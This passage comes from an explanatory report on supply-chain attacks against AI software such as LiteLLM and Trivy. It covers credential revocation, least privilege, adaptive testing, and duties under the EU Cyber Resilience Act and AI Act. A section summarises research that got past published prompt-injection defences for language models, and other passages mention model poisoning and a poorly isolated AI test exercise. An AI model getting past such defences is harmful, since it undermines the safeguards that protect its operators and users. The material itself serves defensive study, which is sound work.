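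| Confirmation to cutting off the known credentials | 1 hour 54 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Confirmation to cutting off the last credential | 30 hours | 90 minutes |
| Confirmation to finding the cause | 23 hours | 1 day |

The targets are judgements based on the October attack. A team that met them would have cut off its last credential by about 15:40, half an hour before the attacker began testing. Grafana Labs had to check 1,200 repositories, so it would be unfair to hold it to targets meant for one chatbot.

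The time taken to revoke the last credential matters more than the average time. If a team revokes 99 of 100 keys within ten minutes and forgets the other, its average looks excellent but the attacker still has access.

A team can measure most of these times without waiting for an attack. Once a month, it could pick a package at random and time how long it takes to list every system that runs that package. It could also revoke a test key and time how long the key keeps working.

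### Replacing credentials

The attack on the Trivy scanner, which led to LiteLLM's March compromise, might have ended three weeks earlier if Aqua Security had replaced all its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the company replaced credentials on 1 March, after an earlier break-in, but some of the old ones still worked. The attackers published malicious versions on 19 March. Aqua Security removed them within about three hours, but the attackers got back in on 22 March.

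The order in which credentials were replaced may have been part of the problem. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* reproduces a public description of the incident, which says the replacement took a few days and that an attacker with one valid token could have used it to steal the new secrets. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore advises companies to revoke all credentials at once before issuing any replacements. This causes an outage, but an hour's outage does little harm if the system is a chatbot that answers questions about parental leave.

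Attackers have also adapted to the quick revocation of stolen tokens. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, describes how the Mini Shai-Hulud worm monitored the token it had stolen and was set to delete the developer's files if anyone revoked the token. Infinum told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs on their own. It planned to disconnect and copy any infected machines before revoking anything, but a central scan of every machine found no infections.

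Infinum's caution makes sense for a laptop that holds the only copy of someone's work, although the thief can use the token in the meantime. It makes less sense for a gateway that the team can rebuild in minutes and whose stolen keys are worth far more than its files.

Some keys also must be replaced more slowly because other people depend on them. The TanStack attack reached two employee devices at OpenAI, and the affected code repositories contained the certificates that identify its apps as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that revoking the old macOS certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing or opening its apps. OpenAI gave users 30 days to update and meanwhile blocked new software from getting Apple's approval under the old certificate. A team should identify such keys in advance and decide how to limit their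 misuse during the delay.

### Limiting the damage

Screening will sometimes fail, so a company also needs controls that limit what a malicious component can do.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. The credential stolen from Grafana Labs allowed its holder to copy every repository, including private ones containing business contacts' names and email addresses. The chatbot's gateway could use provider keys that have a spending limit and work only for the models it needs. With a limit of $200 a day on each of ten keys, thieves could run up at most $2,000 a day in charges.

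Separate build and run environments keep a compromise in one from reaching the other. Grafana Labs found no unauthorised access to its customers' production systems, although the attacker had its source code. Aqua Security reports that the malicious Trivy release never entered its commercial product, which has its own pipelines and secrets. But the commercial version also lags behind the open-source one and goes through a security review, so it's hard to tell how much of the protection came from the separation rather than the delay.

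Restricting outgoing connections can stop malware from sending out stolen data. The chatbot's gateway needs to contact only a few AI providers and internal servers, so the team can block everything else. This is harder on build machines, which usually need access to GitHub. The malware in the Trivy attack could upload stolen data to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, so a rule that allowed GitHub would not have blocked the upload.

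Short-lived credentials help most when a thief is slow to use them. The first known misuse at Grafana Labs came 60 hours after the malicious code ran, and a one-hour token would have expired by then. Short-lived credentials help much less if the attacker controls a workflow that can request new ones, as in the TanStack attack.

Runtime monitoring tracks what programs and accounts do. TanStack learned of its compromise from outside security researchers, as InfoQ (2026) reports, and Grafana Labs learned of its own from the attacker's extortion demand. The attacker had begun copying Grafana Labs' repositories 43 hours before its security team heard about the demand. An alert for an automated account that suddenly downloads everything might have caught this, and the company has since added more alerts. Someone must be awake to respond to them, as LiteLLM found in October.

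### Testing against someone who knows the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Computer security has largely adopted this principle. A test that uses only old attacks measures how well a defence handles those attacks, but an adaptive attacker will study the defence and try something else.

Machine-learning researchers had to relearn this with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. In a 2013 case, changes too small for people to see made a model label a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers proposed many defences, and others repeatedly broke them with variants of known attacks. The defences had looked strong because their designers had tested them against attacks not adapted to them, or had given the attacker little computing power.

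Researchers made the same mistake with language models, often testing defences on fixed lists of malicious prompts that had worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found near-zero success for attackers.

Those defences can still be useful despite this result. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources to test whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A criminal who would need several days of work to break a defence may choose an easier target. But its designers should then describe it as a way to make attacks harder, and measure how much effort it adds.

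### Adaptive tests for package scanners

Guo and colleagues found that most malicious npm packages used no evasion technique. They attribute this partly to npm's failure to scan packages before publication, which gave attackers little reason to hide. Testing package scanners this way is still useful, because attackers have more reason to hide as registries and companies scan more. *Trident* (2026) cites research which found that other malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until nothing flags them.

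A good test therefore gives separate results for ordinary recent malware and for packages altered to evade the scanner being tested. Montaruli and colleagues measured both. They also altered a fresh set of packages to evade the retrained detector, which is a much harder test than reusing the set that had fooled the old one. The fresh set still used the same kinds of disguise, so the detector's 87% score is weak evidence of how well it would catch a new kind.

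They then used their 216 malicious PyPI releases to compare ways of updating the detector, allowing false alarms on up to 1% of harmless releases.

| What the detector learned from | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| An older collection of packages | 147 | 798 |
| The collection plus disguised packages | 153 | 792 |
| The collection plus PyPI releases from late 2024 | 167 | 786 |
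| All of these | 180 | 781 |

Newer releases helped more than disguised packages, which makes sense if most attackers weren't using disguises. The gain of six from disguised packages alone is small enough that it could be partly chance. A team with limited time should probably collect recent malware before preparing for disguises.

Updating a detector also gives attackers a new target. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied tools that warn when malware has changed. They showed that attacks designed for malware classifiers affect these tools differently, so each needs its own test. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training a detector to resist one kind of attacker didn't make it resist another.

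### Adaptive tests for release controls

A fixed test of a release pipeline would repeat the last attack. LiteLLM's March fixes would probably have passed, because a stolen PyPI token would no longer have worked. An adaptive tester would have asked what an attacker would try next, and might have started with a token belonging to the owner of the GitHub organisation.

A project can run this test on a copy of its pipeline that publishes only to a private registry. The tester gets the owner's token and a full description of the controls, and tries to publish a harmless change without anyone noticing. The project passes if a control that the token can't switch off blocks the release, or if an alert reaches someone who can stop it in time. The project should also record how long the tester needed, to tell whether later changes help.

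The company with the chatbot could test its own defences with a harmless package that tries to read a fake key and contact an address outside the approved list. If nobody notices, the company has found a gap in its monitoring without losing anything. The test machines must be properly isolated, unlike those in the Claude Mythos 5 exercise.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

A team that designs such tests needs to know what attackers are doing elsewhere. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It describes attackers' goals, their techniques, ways to counter them and real cases. Each technique also has a maturity rating. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in research. A team can use the ratings to deal first with techniques that real attackers have used.

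MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists changes to ATLAS in 18 months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about one every three months. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that the catalogue grew from 66 techniques to 84 by November 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates it monthly and has started publishing rapid reports on major incidents. Even monthly updates are too slow to warn of a malicious release that is available for only two hours, so ATLAS is more useful for planning than for alerts.

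OWASP's top-ten lists are shorter and change less often. OWASP (2025) published its first list for AI agents in December 2025 and wrote the entries in response to real incidents. One entry covers agents' supply chains, including tool servers. OWASP released the third version of its list for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names supply chain risks just after the top three.

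OWASP ranks the risks in its language-model list mainly by a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition it also analysed a collection of incidents for the first time, 7,714 of them according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). In prompt injection, text given to a model makes it behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Practitioners ranked this risk first, but it wouldn't have made the list on incident counts alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports.

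OWASP says few successful prompt injection attacks become public because teams work hard to prevent them. That is plausible, but someone could justify a high ranking for any risk with few incidents in the same way. Figures on attempted attacks, or on companies with weak defences, would help to test the explanation.

Evidence that using these lists reduces incidents is lacking. Cunningham and Dotter count new techniques and case studies, and OWASP (2026) reports 10,000 downloads in 48 hours, but neither figure measures attacks prevented. Comparing companies that follow the lists with companies that don't would be difficult, because those that do probably also spend more on security.

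Ticking off entries can also make defences look stronger than they are. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, a broader catalogue. CTID, a MITRE research centre, warns that matching detection rules to ATT&CK doesn't show how deep or good the coverage is. A company might mark malicious packages as "covered" because it has a scanner, even if the scanner catches only a third of them.

### Objections to adaptive security

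Critics complain that "adaptive" is often just a sales word. The complaint is fair when a vendor can't say what changed or whether it helped.

Some defences also need less adapting than others, and a tool that keeps working is a better choice for a buyer than one that changes often. Guo and colleagues tested tools with fixed settings on malware from different years. Packj's static version caught more than 97% in every period, although about half its alarms were false. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards. GuardDog's results fell and then recovered, which the researchers credit to updates of its rules. But they didn't change the tools between periods, so GuardDog could equally have recovered because later malware fit rules it already had.

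Constant change also takes work and can weaken defences. Grafana Labs stopped all non-critical code changes for eight days and carried out about 3,800 reviews. At an assumed 15 minutes each, those reviews would take one person around six months. When Montaruli and colleagues added too many disguised packages to their detector's training data, the detector caught 146 of 354 malicious releases in another test, compared with 242 before. Even reorganising a catalogue creates work. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split one of ATT&CK's categories in two, so companies had to re-sort the rules they had filed under it.

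The best response is to make fewer changes and test each one before relying on it. Introducing a change in stages limits the harm from mistakes, but it leaves some machines unprotected for longer. After an attack through the axios library in March, OpenAI began introducing waiting periods, but the two devices that downloaded the malicious TanStack package in May didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download. Starting with the machines that hold the most valuable credentials would reduce the risk from this delay.

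The most serious objection is that learning from the last incident can leave a company unprepared for the next. In November 2025 a worm infected packages from PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use products. ilert's *Postmortem Library* records that PostHog responded by moving to Trusted Publishing, among other changes. Six months later, the TanStack attacker published malicious packages through Trusted Publishing.

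But PostHog also introduced a waiting period and stricter reviews of changes to its workflows, which both address more than the attack it had just suffered. OpenAI's experience also supports learning from incidents, because the lesson from March was right for May, but the company hadn't finished applying it. Aqua Security, LiteLLM and Grafana Labs each left a credential working after they thought they had dealt with the danger. A company that had studied the first case closely could have avoided repeating the mistake.

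These accounts come mostly from companies that attackers breached, and a company whose changes prevented an attack usually has nothing to publish. Insurers may be better able to measure how much adapting helps, because they could compare claims from similar companies before and after a particular change.

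## Who is responsible for screening open-source components?

In the European Union, a company that sells a software product will have to check the open-source components inside it from December 2027, and it already has to report serious attacks on the product. Volunteers who publish components for free have almost no legal duties. Outside the EU, most guidance is voluntary. Putting the main duty on the seller makes sense, because the seller chooses the components and earns money from the product. But that duty doesn't fund work that would protect everyone, such as checking new releases on PyPI before anyone can install them.

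### The company that uses the component

A company knows things about its own systems that nobody upstream can, such as which keys a component could read. It also decides whether to install the component, and it can pin versions, wait before adopting new releases and isolate the component. But if every company did its own screening, thousands would repeat the same checks, and many have no security staff. LiteLLM's users also could not have revoked the master key that let the attacker in last October.

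Companies also have too little reason to do work that mostly helps others. Suppose 1,000 companies use a library. A full audit would cost €50,000 and save each company €1,000 in expected losses. The audit would save the group €1 million, but a company that paid for it alone would spend 50 times what it saved, so each company does better if another one pays.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can be excluded. A repaired open-source library fits this description well, but screening results fit it less well because whoever has them can keep them private. Sonatype says its customers were protected from LiteLLM's malicious March releases long before everyone else. The market can therefore supply screening to companies that pay for it, but it is worse at getting the underlying code repaired.

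### The maintainer

Maintainers can prevent some attacks with far less effort than users can. Only maintainers can secure the project's accounts, delete old tokens and decide who may approve a release, and a few hours of this work protects every user.

Maintainers reply that they never promised to screen their code. The MIT licence, which many AI libraries use, provides the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". A volunteer who publishes code under it has no contract with the companies that use the code and receives nothing from them. On this view, a company that wants a guarantee should buy one or write the code itself.

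This is a good argument against making volunteers pay for a company's losses, but a weaker one against requiring basic precautions, since it is reasonable to expect a maintainer with millions of users to delete an unused token. But volunteers can quit, and many already struggle with the number of security reports they get. An abandoned library would be worse for its users than one with an imperfect release process. The argument is weakest for companies that publish free software to attract paying customers, as LiteLLM does.

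### The registry or model hub

A registry can check a release once, and remove it if necessary, on behalf of all its users. At its strict setting, the detector from Montaruli and colleagues raised so few false alarms across PyPI that one employee could review them, but it missed more than half of the malicious releases.

A registry can't tell whether a package that reads files and contacts a server is acceptable inside a particular company. If it held releases for review, it would delay urgent fixes, and users might start treating a listing as a guarantee. It would also gain a lot of power over what people can publish. These are reasons to limit the registry's job to automatic scans and a short hold on suspicious releases, but not to eliminate it.

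### The state

Governments can compel companies to act and can pay for work that no single company would fund. They can also gather information across industries. Under the EU's new rules, for example, national authorities can ask manufacturers for their software inventories to find out which open-source components Europe depends on most.

But a government office could hardly have reviewed LiteLLM 1.107.0 in the 1 hour and 44 minutes it was on PyPI. Governments also have little authority over volunteers abroad, and rules that frightened volunteers away would leave components without maintainers. Governments are better suited to assigning duties and funding shared work than to examining releases.

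### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the most detailed binding law on this question. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Under the Act, a company that sells such a product under its own name is the manufacturer, even if the product is only software.

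Manufacturers will have to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones whose authors have no duties under the Act. The preamble suggests four checks, and a manufacturer should use one or more of them depending on the risk:

- whether the component has a CE mark, the sign that its maker declares it meets EU rules
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
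- whether it passes additional security tests

The first three checks would have done little against the October attack on LiteLLM. The project published updates constantly, no database listed the malicious version when it came out, and a free component normally has no CE mark to check. Only additional tests of the new release could have exposed the malicious code. The list mainly helps find neglected software with known flaws. A manufacturer that did only the easy checks on an AI gateway would struggle to argue that its diligence matched the risk, but the Act leaves that judgement to the manufacturer and, later, the authorities.

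The inventory requirement has a similar gap. A manufacturer must draw up an SBOM, but the SBOM only has to cover "top-level dependencies". Some companies got LiteLLM because an agent framework installed it. They could meet the minimum with an SBOM that omits LiteLLM, and then be unable to find it quickly after an attack.

Other duties go beyond what many companies do now. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. It must handle vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. If a volunteer abandons a library in the second year, the manufacturer has to repair or replace it. This gives companies a financial reason to help keep their dependencies maintained, though the Act does not require them to pay maintainers.

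Manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which would help customers who want to install fixes at once and wait a week for everything else. Manufacturers may delay publishing details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to update, if they can justify the delay, so the Act leaves some room for private early fixes like LiteLLM's.

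The Act contains a modest version of adaptive security. Manufacturers must test their products regularly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that they must also review whether new threats or vulnerabilities require different tests. They can't base the acceptable level of risk on their budget or commercial strategy.

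Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. A product that went on sale before then is exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. The detailed technical standards are also late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first appeared on 18 November 2026, with over 30 more in preparation. A manufacturer that follows a standard will be legally presumed to comply, but only after the EU's Official Journal has listed that standard.

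The company with the parental-leave chatbot has no duties under this Act, because it uses the chatbot internally and doesn't sell it. The Act also generally excludes software that customers use only through a website, unless it supports a product that they install. Much AI software is delivered this way, so the Act won't cover a large share of the products built on components like LiteLLM. NIS2, a separate EU law on network security, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers.

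### Stewards, volunteers and registries

The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations and some companies, that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it going. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks. It can't be fined for breaking these rules.

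The Act doesn't cover individual volunteers who publish software for free or people who contribute code to a project that someone else controls. Orrick adds that under the guidance, a project doesn't become commercial by having a donation link, even if donations exceed its costs, or by offering support for separate purchase. A maintainer can therefore earn some money without taking on a manufacturer's duties, as long as donations aren't a disguised price.

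Hosting software on an open registry doesn't count as selling it, so PyPI has no duty under the Act to screen what people upload. The foundation that runs a registry could still be a steward of particular projects that it sustains.

*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported OpenSSF's June 2026 warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act or unready for it. The figure is probably less serious than it sounds, because many of those people have no duties under the Act. It matters more if it includes companies that sell products and don't realise they count as manufacturers.

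LiteLLM is a harder case because it has a free edition and a paid one. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that offers both is the manufacturer of the edition it sells and the steward of the one it gives away. But Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that the Act's wording doesn't clearly allow this. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to rule out being both. The French text has "the manufacturer", which seems to allow both roles, but not for the same product. All language versions are equally valid, and a court could disagree with the guidance because it isn't binding.

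It is also unclear whether LiteLLM had to report the October attack. The malicious version was the free one, and the enterprise release was unaffected. However, manufacturers must report incidents "capable of" introducing malicious code into a product, and the attacker controlled the company's whole GitHub organisation, so LiteLLM may have had to report the attack if it sells its enterprise edition for installation in the EU. Its duties as a steward are less certain. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists stewards alongside manufacturers and gives no later date for them. But the only article of the Act that applies from September 2026 covers manufacturers' reporting, and the article that extends reporting to stewards seems to apply from December 2027.

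### A compromised library in a European product

Suppose a firm in Lyon sells personnel software that customers install on their own servers. The software reads scanned documents with a free AI library that two volunteers maintain. In December 2026 an attacker steals a volunteer's token and publishes a malicious version of the library, which the firm's build system installs automatically. The firm ships it to 300 customers and learns of the attack at 10:00 on a Thursday.

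Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. The attack is a severe incident under the Act because it put malicious code into a product. The firm reports it through a single EU platform, which passes the information to the French response team and ENISA.

| Deadline | What the firm must report |
|---|---|
| Friday, 10:00 | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act and, where applicable, the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
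| Sunday, 10:00 | The nature of the incident and a first assessment |
| One month after the second report | A detailed account with the likely cause, the impact and the measures taken |

The firm must also tell affected customers what happened and how they can protect themselves, which is far more urgent than the early warning. The attacker behind LiteLLM's October release was testing stolen credentials the same day, so a customer who heard on Friday morning would probably be too late. The firm also has to fill in the official form by hand. According to Fermigier, the form had around 20 text fields and accepted no attachments when the platform opened.

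If the volunteers had made an honest mistake instead, the firm would have to report it only if attackers were exploiting it in the firm's product. Fermigier explains that a flaw in a dependency doesn't count if the product can never run the faulty code. The firm would need reachability analysis to establish that, and such analysis is sometimes wrong.

Neither the volunteers nor PyPI has to report anything. A foundation that gave the library sustained support would be a steward, and its reporting duty would cover attacks on the systems it provides for development.

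The firm has little to fear from the Act if it reports late in 2026 because, on a plain reading, the article on fines doesn't apply until December 2027. After that, a manufacturer that breaks the main rules will face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €600 million. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for other failures, and authorities must take their size into account.

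If the same attack happened in 2028, the authorities could also ask how the firm had checked the library. A firm that had pinned the library, scanned each new version and waited a few days before installing it could make a good case that it had been diligent, even if the attack had got through. The Lyon firm would have a poor case because it installed every release automatically.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or the loss of private data. A business that faced a large bill because its AI keys were stolen would have to rely on its contract with the firm that supplied the software. That firm could probably recover nothing from the volunteers who wrote the open-source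 component, because the directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity and the licence disclaims any warranty.

The firm therefore bears most of the loss, which seems fair. It could have used a simple waiting period to keep the attack from reaching its customers, and it can include the cost of such precautions in its price. The volunteers could also have prevented the attack, but they had no income to cover the cost of a mistake.

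### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main security duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A chatbot that only answers questions about parental leave probably isn't high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including tampering with training data or pre-trained components. A provider that builds on a downloaded model will therefore need to consider whether somebody has poisoned it, although scanning the file can't determine this.

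The AI Act normally requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, so that the provider gets the information it needs. Suppliers that publish them under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. LiteLLM's free edition is such a tool, so the Act applies to the system that contains it, not to the library. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on.

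The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system wasn't postponed and has applied since August 2026. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

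If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's essential requirements can generally satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The two laws' main rules start within ten days of each other in December 2027, so a manufacturer can prepare for them together.

### Guidance in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has detailed advice but no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2024 NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which extends its general guidance on secure development to AI. It recommends that developers verify the integrity, provenance and security of models, datasets and other components before using them. This advice and NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile are voluntary.

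Government contracts used to give NIST's general guidance more force. From 2022, the White House budget office required agencies to collect signed statements from software suppliers that they followed certain NIST practices. It withdrew the requirement in January 2026, and each agency now decides what evidence it needs, which can still include the statement or an inventory of components. The change reduces paperwork that may have had little effect on security, but it also weakens one of the few ways the US government could have pushed many suppliers to check their components.

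National cyber agencies from 18 countries endorsed the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in 2023. The guidelines advise developers to assess and monitor their AI supply chains, hold suppliers to the developers' own security standards, and be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier does not meet them. Later guidance, developed under the lead of Australia's cyber agency, focuses on AI supply chains, including data, models, software and hardware.

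The European standards body ETSI has a more precise baseline, EN 304 223, with 13 principles for securing AI models and systems. It requires an operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component to record why. This rule makes someone think about the choice and leaves a record for auditors to examine. But ETSI standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, lists the risk that flaws in a reused or open-source model will spread to systems built on it. It recommends measures for developers, service providers and users. The framework isn't binding by itself, but China also has binding laws on cybersecurity and AI services.

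| Rule or guidance | Who acts | Binding? | Does it reach LiteLLM's free edition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, with lighter duties for stewards | Yes, in stages until December 2027 | Lightly, if LiteLLM is a steward, and through products that contain it |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only through the system |
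| NIST development guidance | Developers and buyers of AI | No | Only if LiteLLM adopts it |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Organisations that use or defend against AI | No, still a draft | Only if LiteLLM adopts it |
| US federal procurement | Agencies and their suppliers | Depends on the agency's terms | Mainly through software an agency buys |
| Joint agency guidelines | Developers and operators of AI systems | No | Only if LiteLLM adopts them |
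| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Only if a law or contract requires it | Mainly through the system |
| China's framework | Developers, service providers and users | No | Mainly through the system |

### Who pays for registries and maintainers

None of these rules provides steady funding for the registries and volunteers that the duties depend on. npm belongs to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face is a business with paying customers. PyPI belongs to the non-profit Python Software Foundation, whose annual budget of about $5 million in 2025 also had to cover much besides PyPI.

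That year the US National Science Foundation offered the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, partly to build tools that would check every new PyPI upload automatically. The Python foundation turned the money down because the terms would have barred it from running any diversity programmes, even with its other funds. The case shows a weakness of relying on the state, which can attach conditions unrelated to security.

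In January 2026 Anthropic gave the same foundation $1.5 million over two years, largely for security. This is about $750,000 a year, or 15% of the foundation's 2025 budget. The funding ends after two years, but PyPI will need to screen uploads for as long as people publish packages.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in joint funding for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and a related project called Alpha-Omega will manage the money. In April, Anthropic announced another $4 million in donations with Project Glasswing, along with up to $100 million in credits for using its model. Credits cost the donor less than their face value and mostly pay for finding flaws rather than fixing them, so a dollar in cash would probably do more good at this point than a dollar in credits.

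Public money pays for some of the work in Europe. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays developers to maintain widely used components. In September, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026) announced a free, EU-funded toolkit that helps small firms identify their components, deal with vulnerabilities and prepare their paperwork. The toolkit should make the Cyber Resilience Act cheaper to follow, but it helps the companies that use open-source software more directly than the people who write it.

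The Act could bring in more private money by allowing the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for free software, which a manufacturer could pay for on behalf of a library it uses. In the example of the €50,000 audit, 100 of the 1,000 companies could pay €500 each. The other 900 could rely on the result without paying, but each of the 100 would still save more than it spent. According to Fermigier, no such scheme existed as of September 2026. An attestation would also need frequent renewal, because an audit of one version is little evidence that the following week's release isn't malicious.

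Registries could instead charge their heaviest commercial users. In September 2025 the organisations behind PyPI and several other registries argued in a joint letter that companies that download packages at very large scale should contribute to the cost. Individuals could keep free access, while companies would pay roughly in proportion to their use. Companies might then download each package once and keep a copy, which would save the registry money but bring in less for screening. Even so, a charge would provide steadier funding than gifts from AI companies, which can stop whenever the companies' priorities change.
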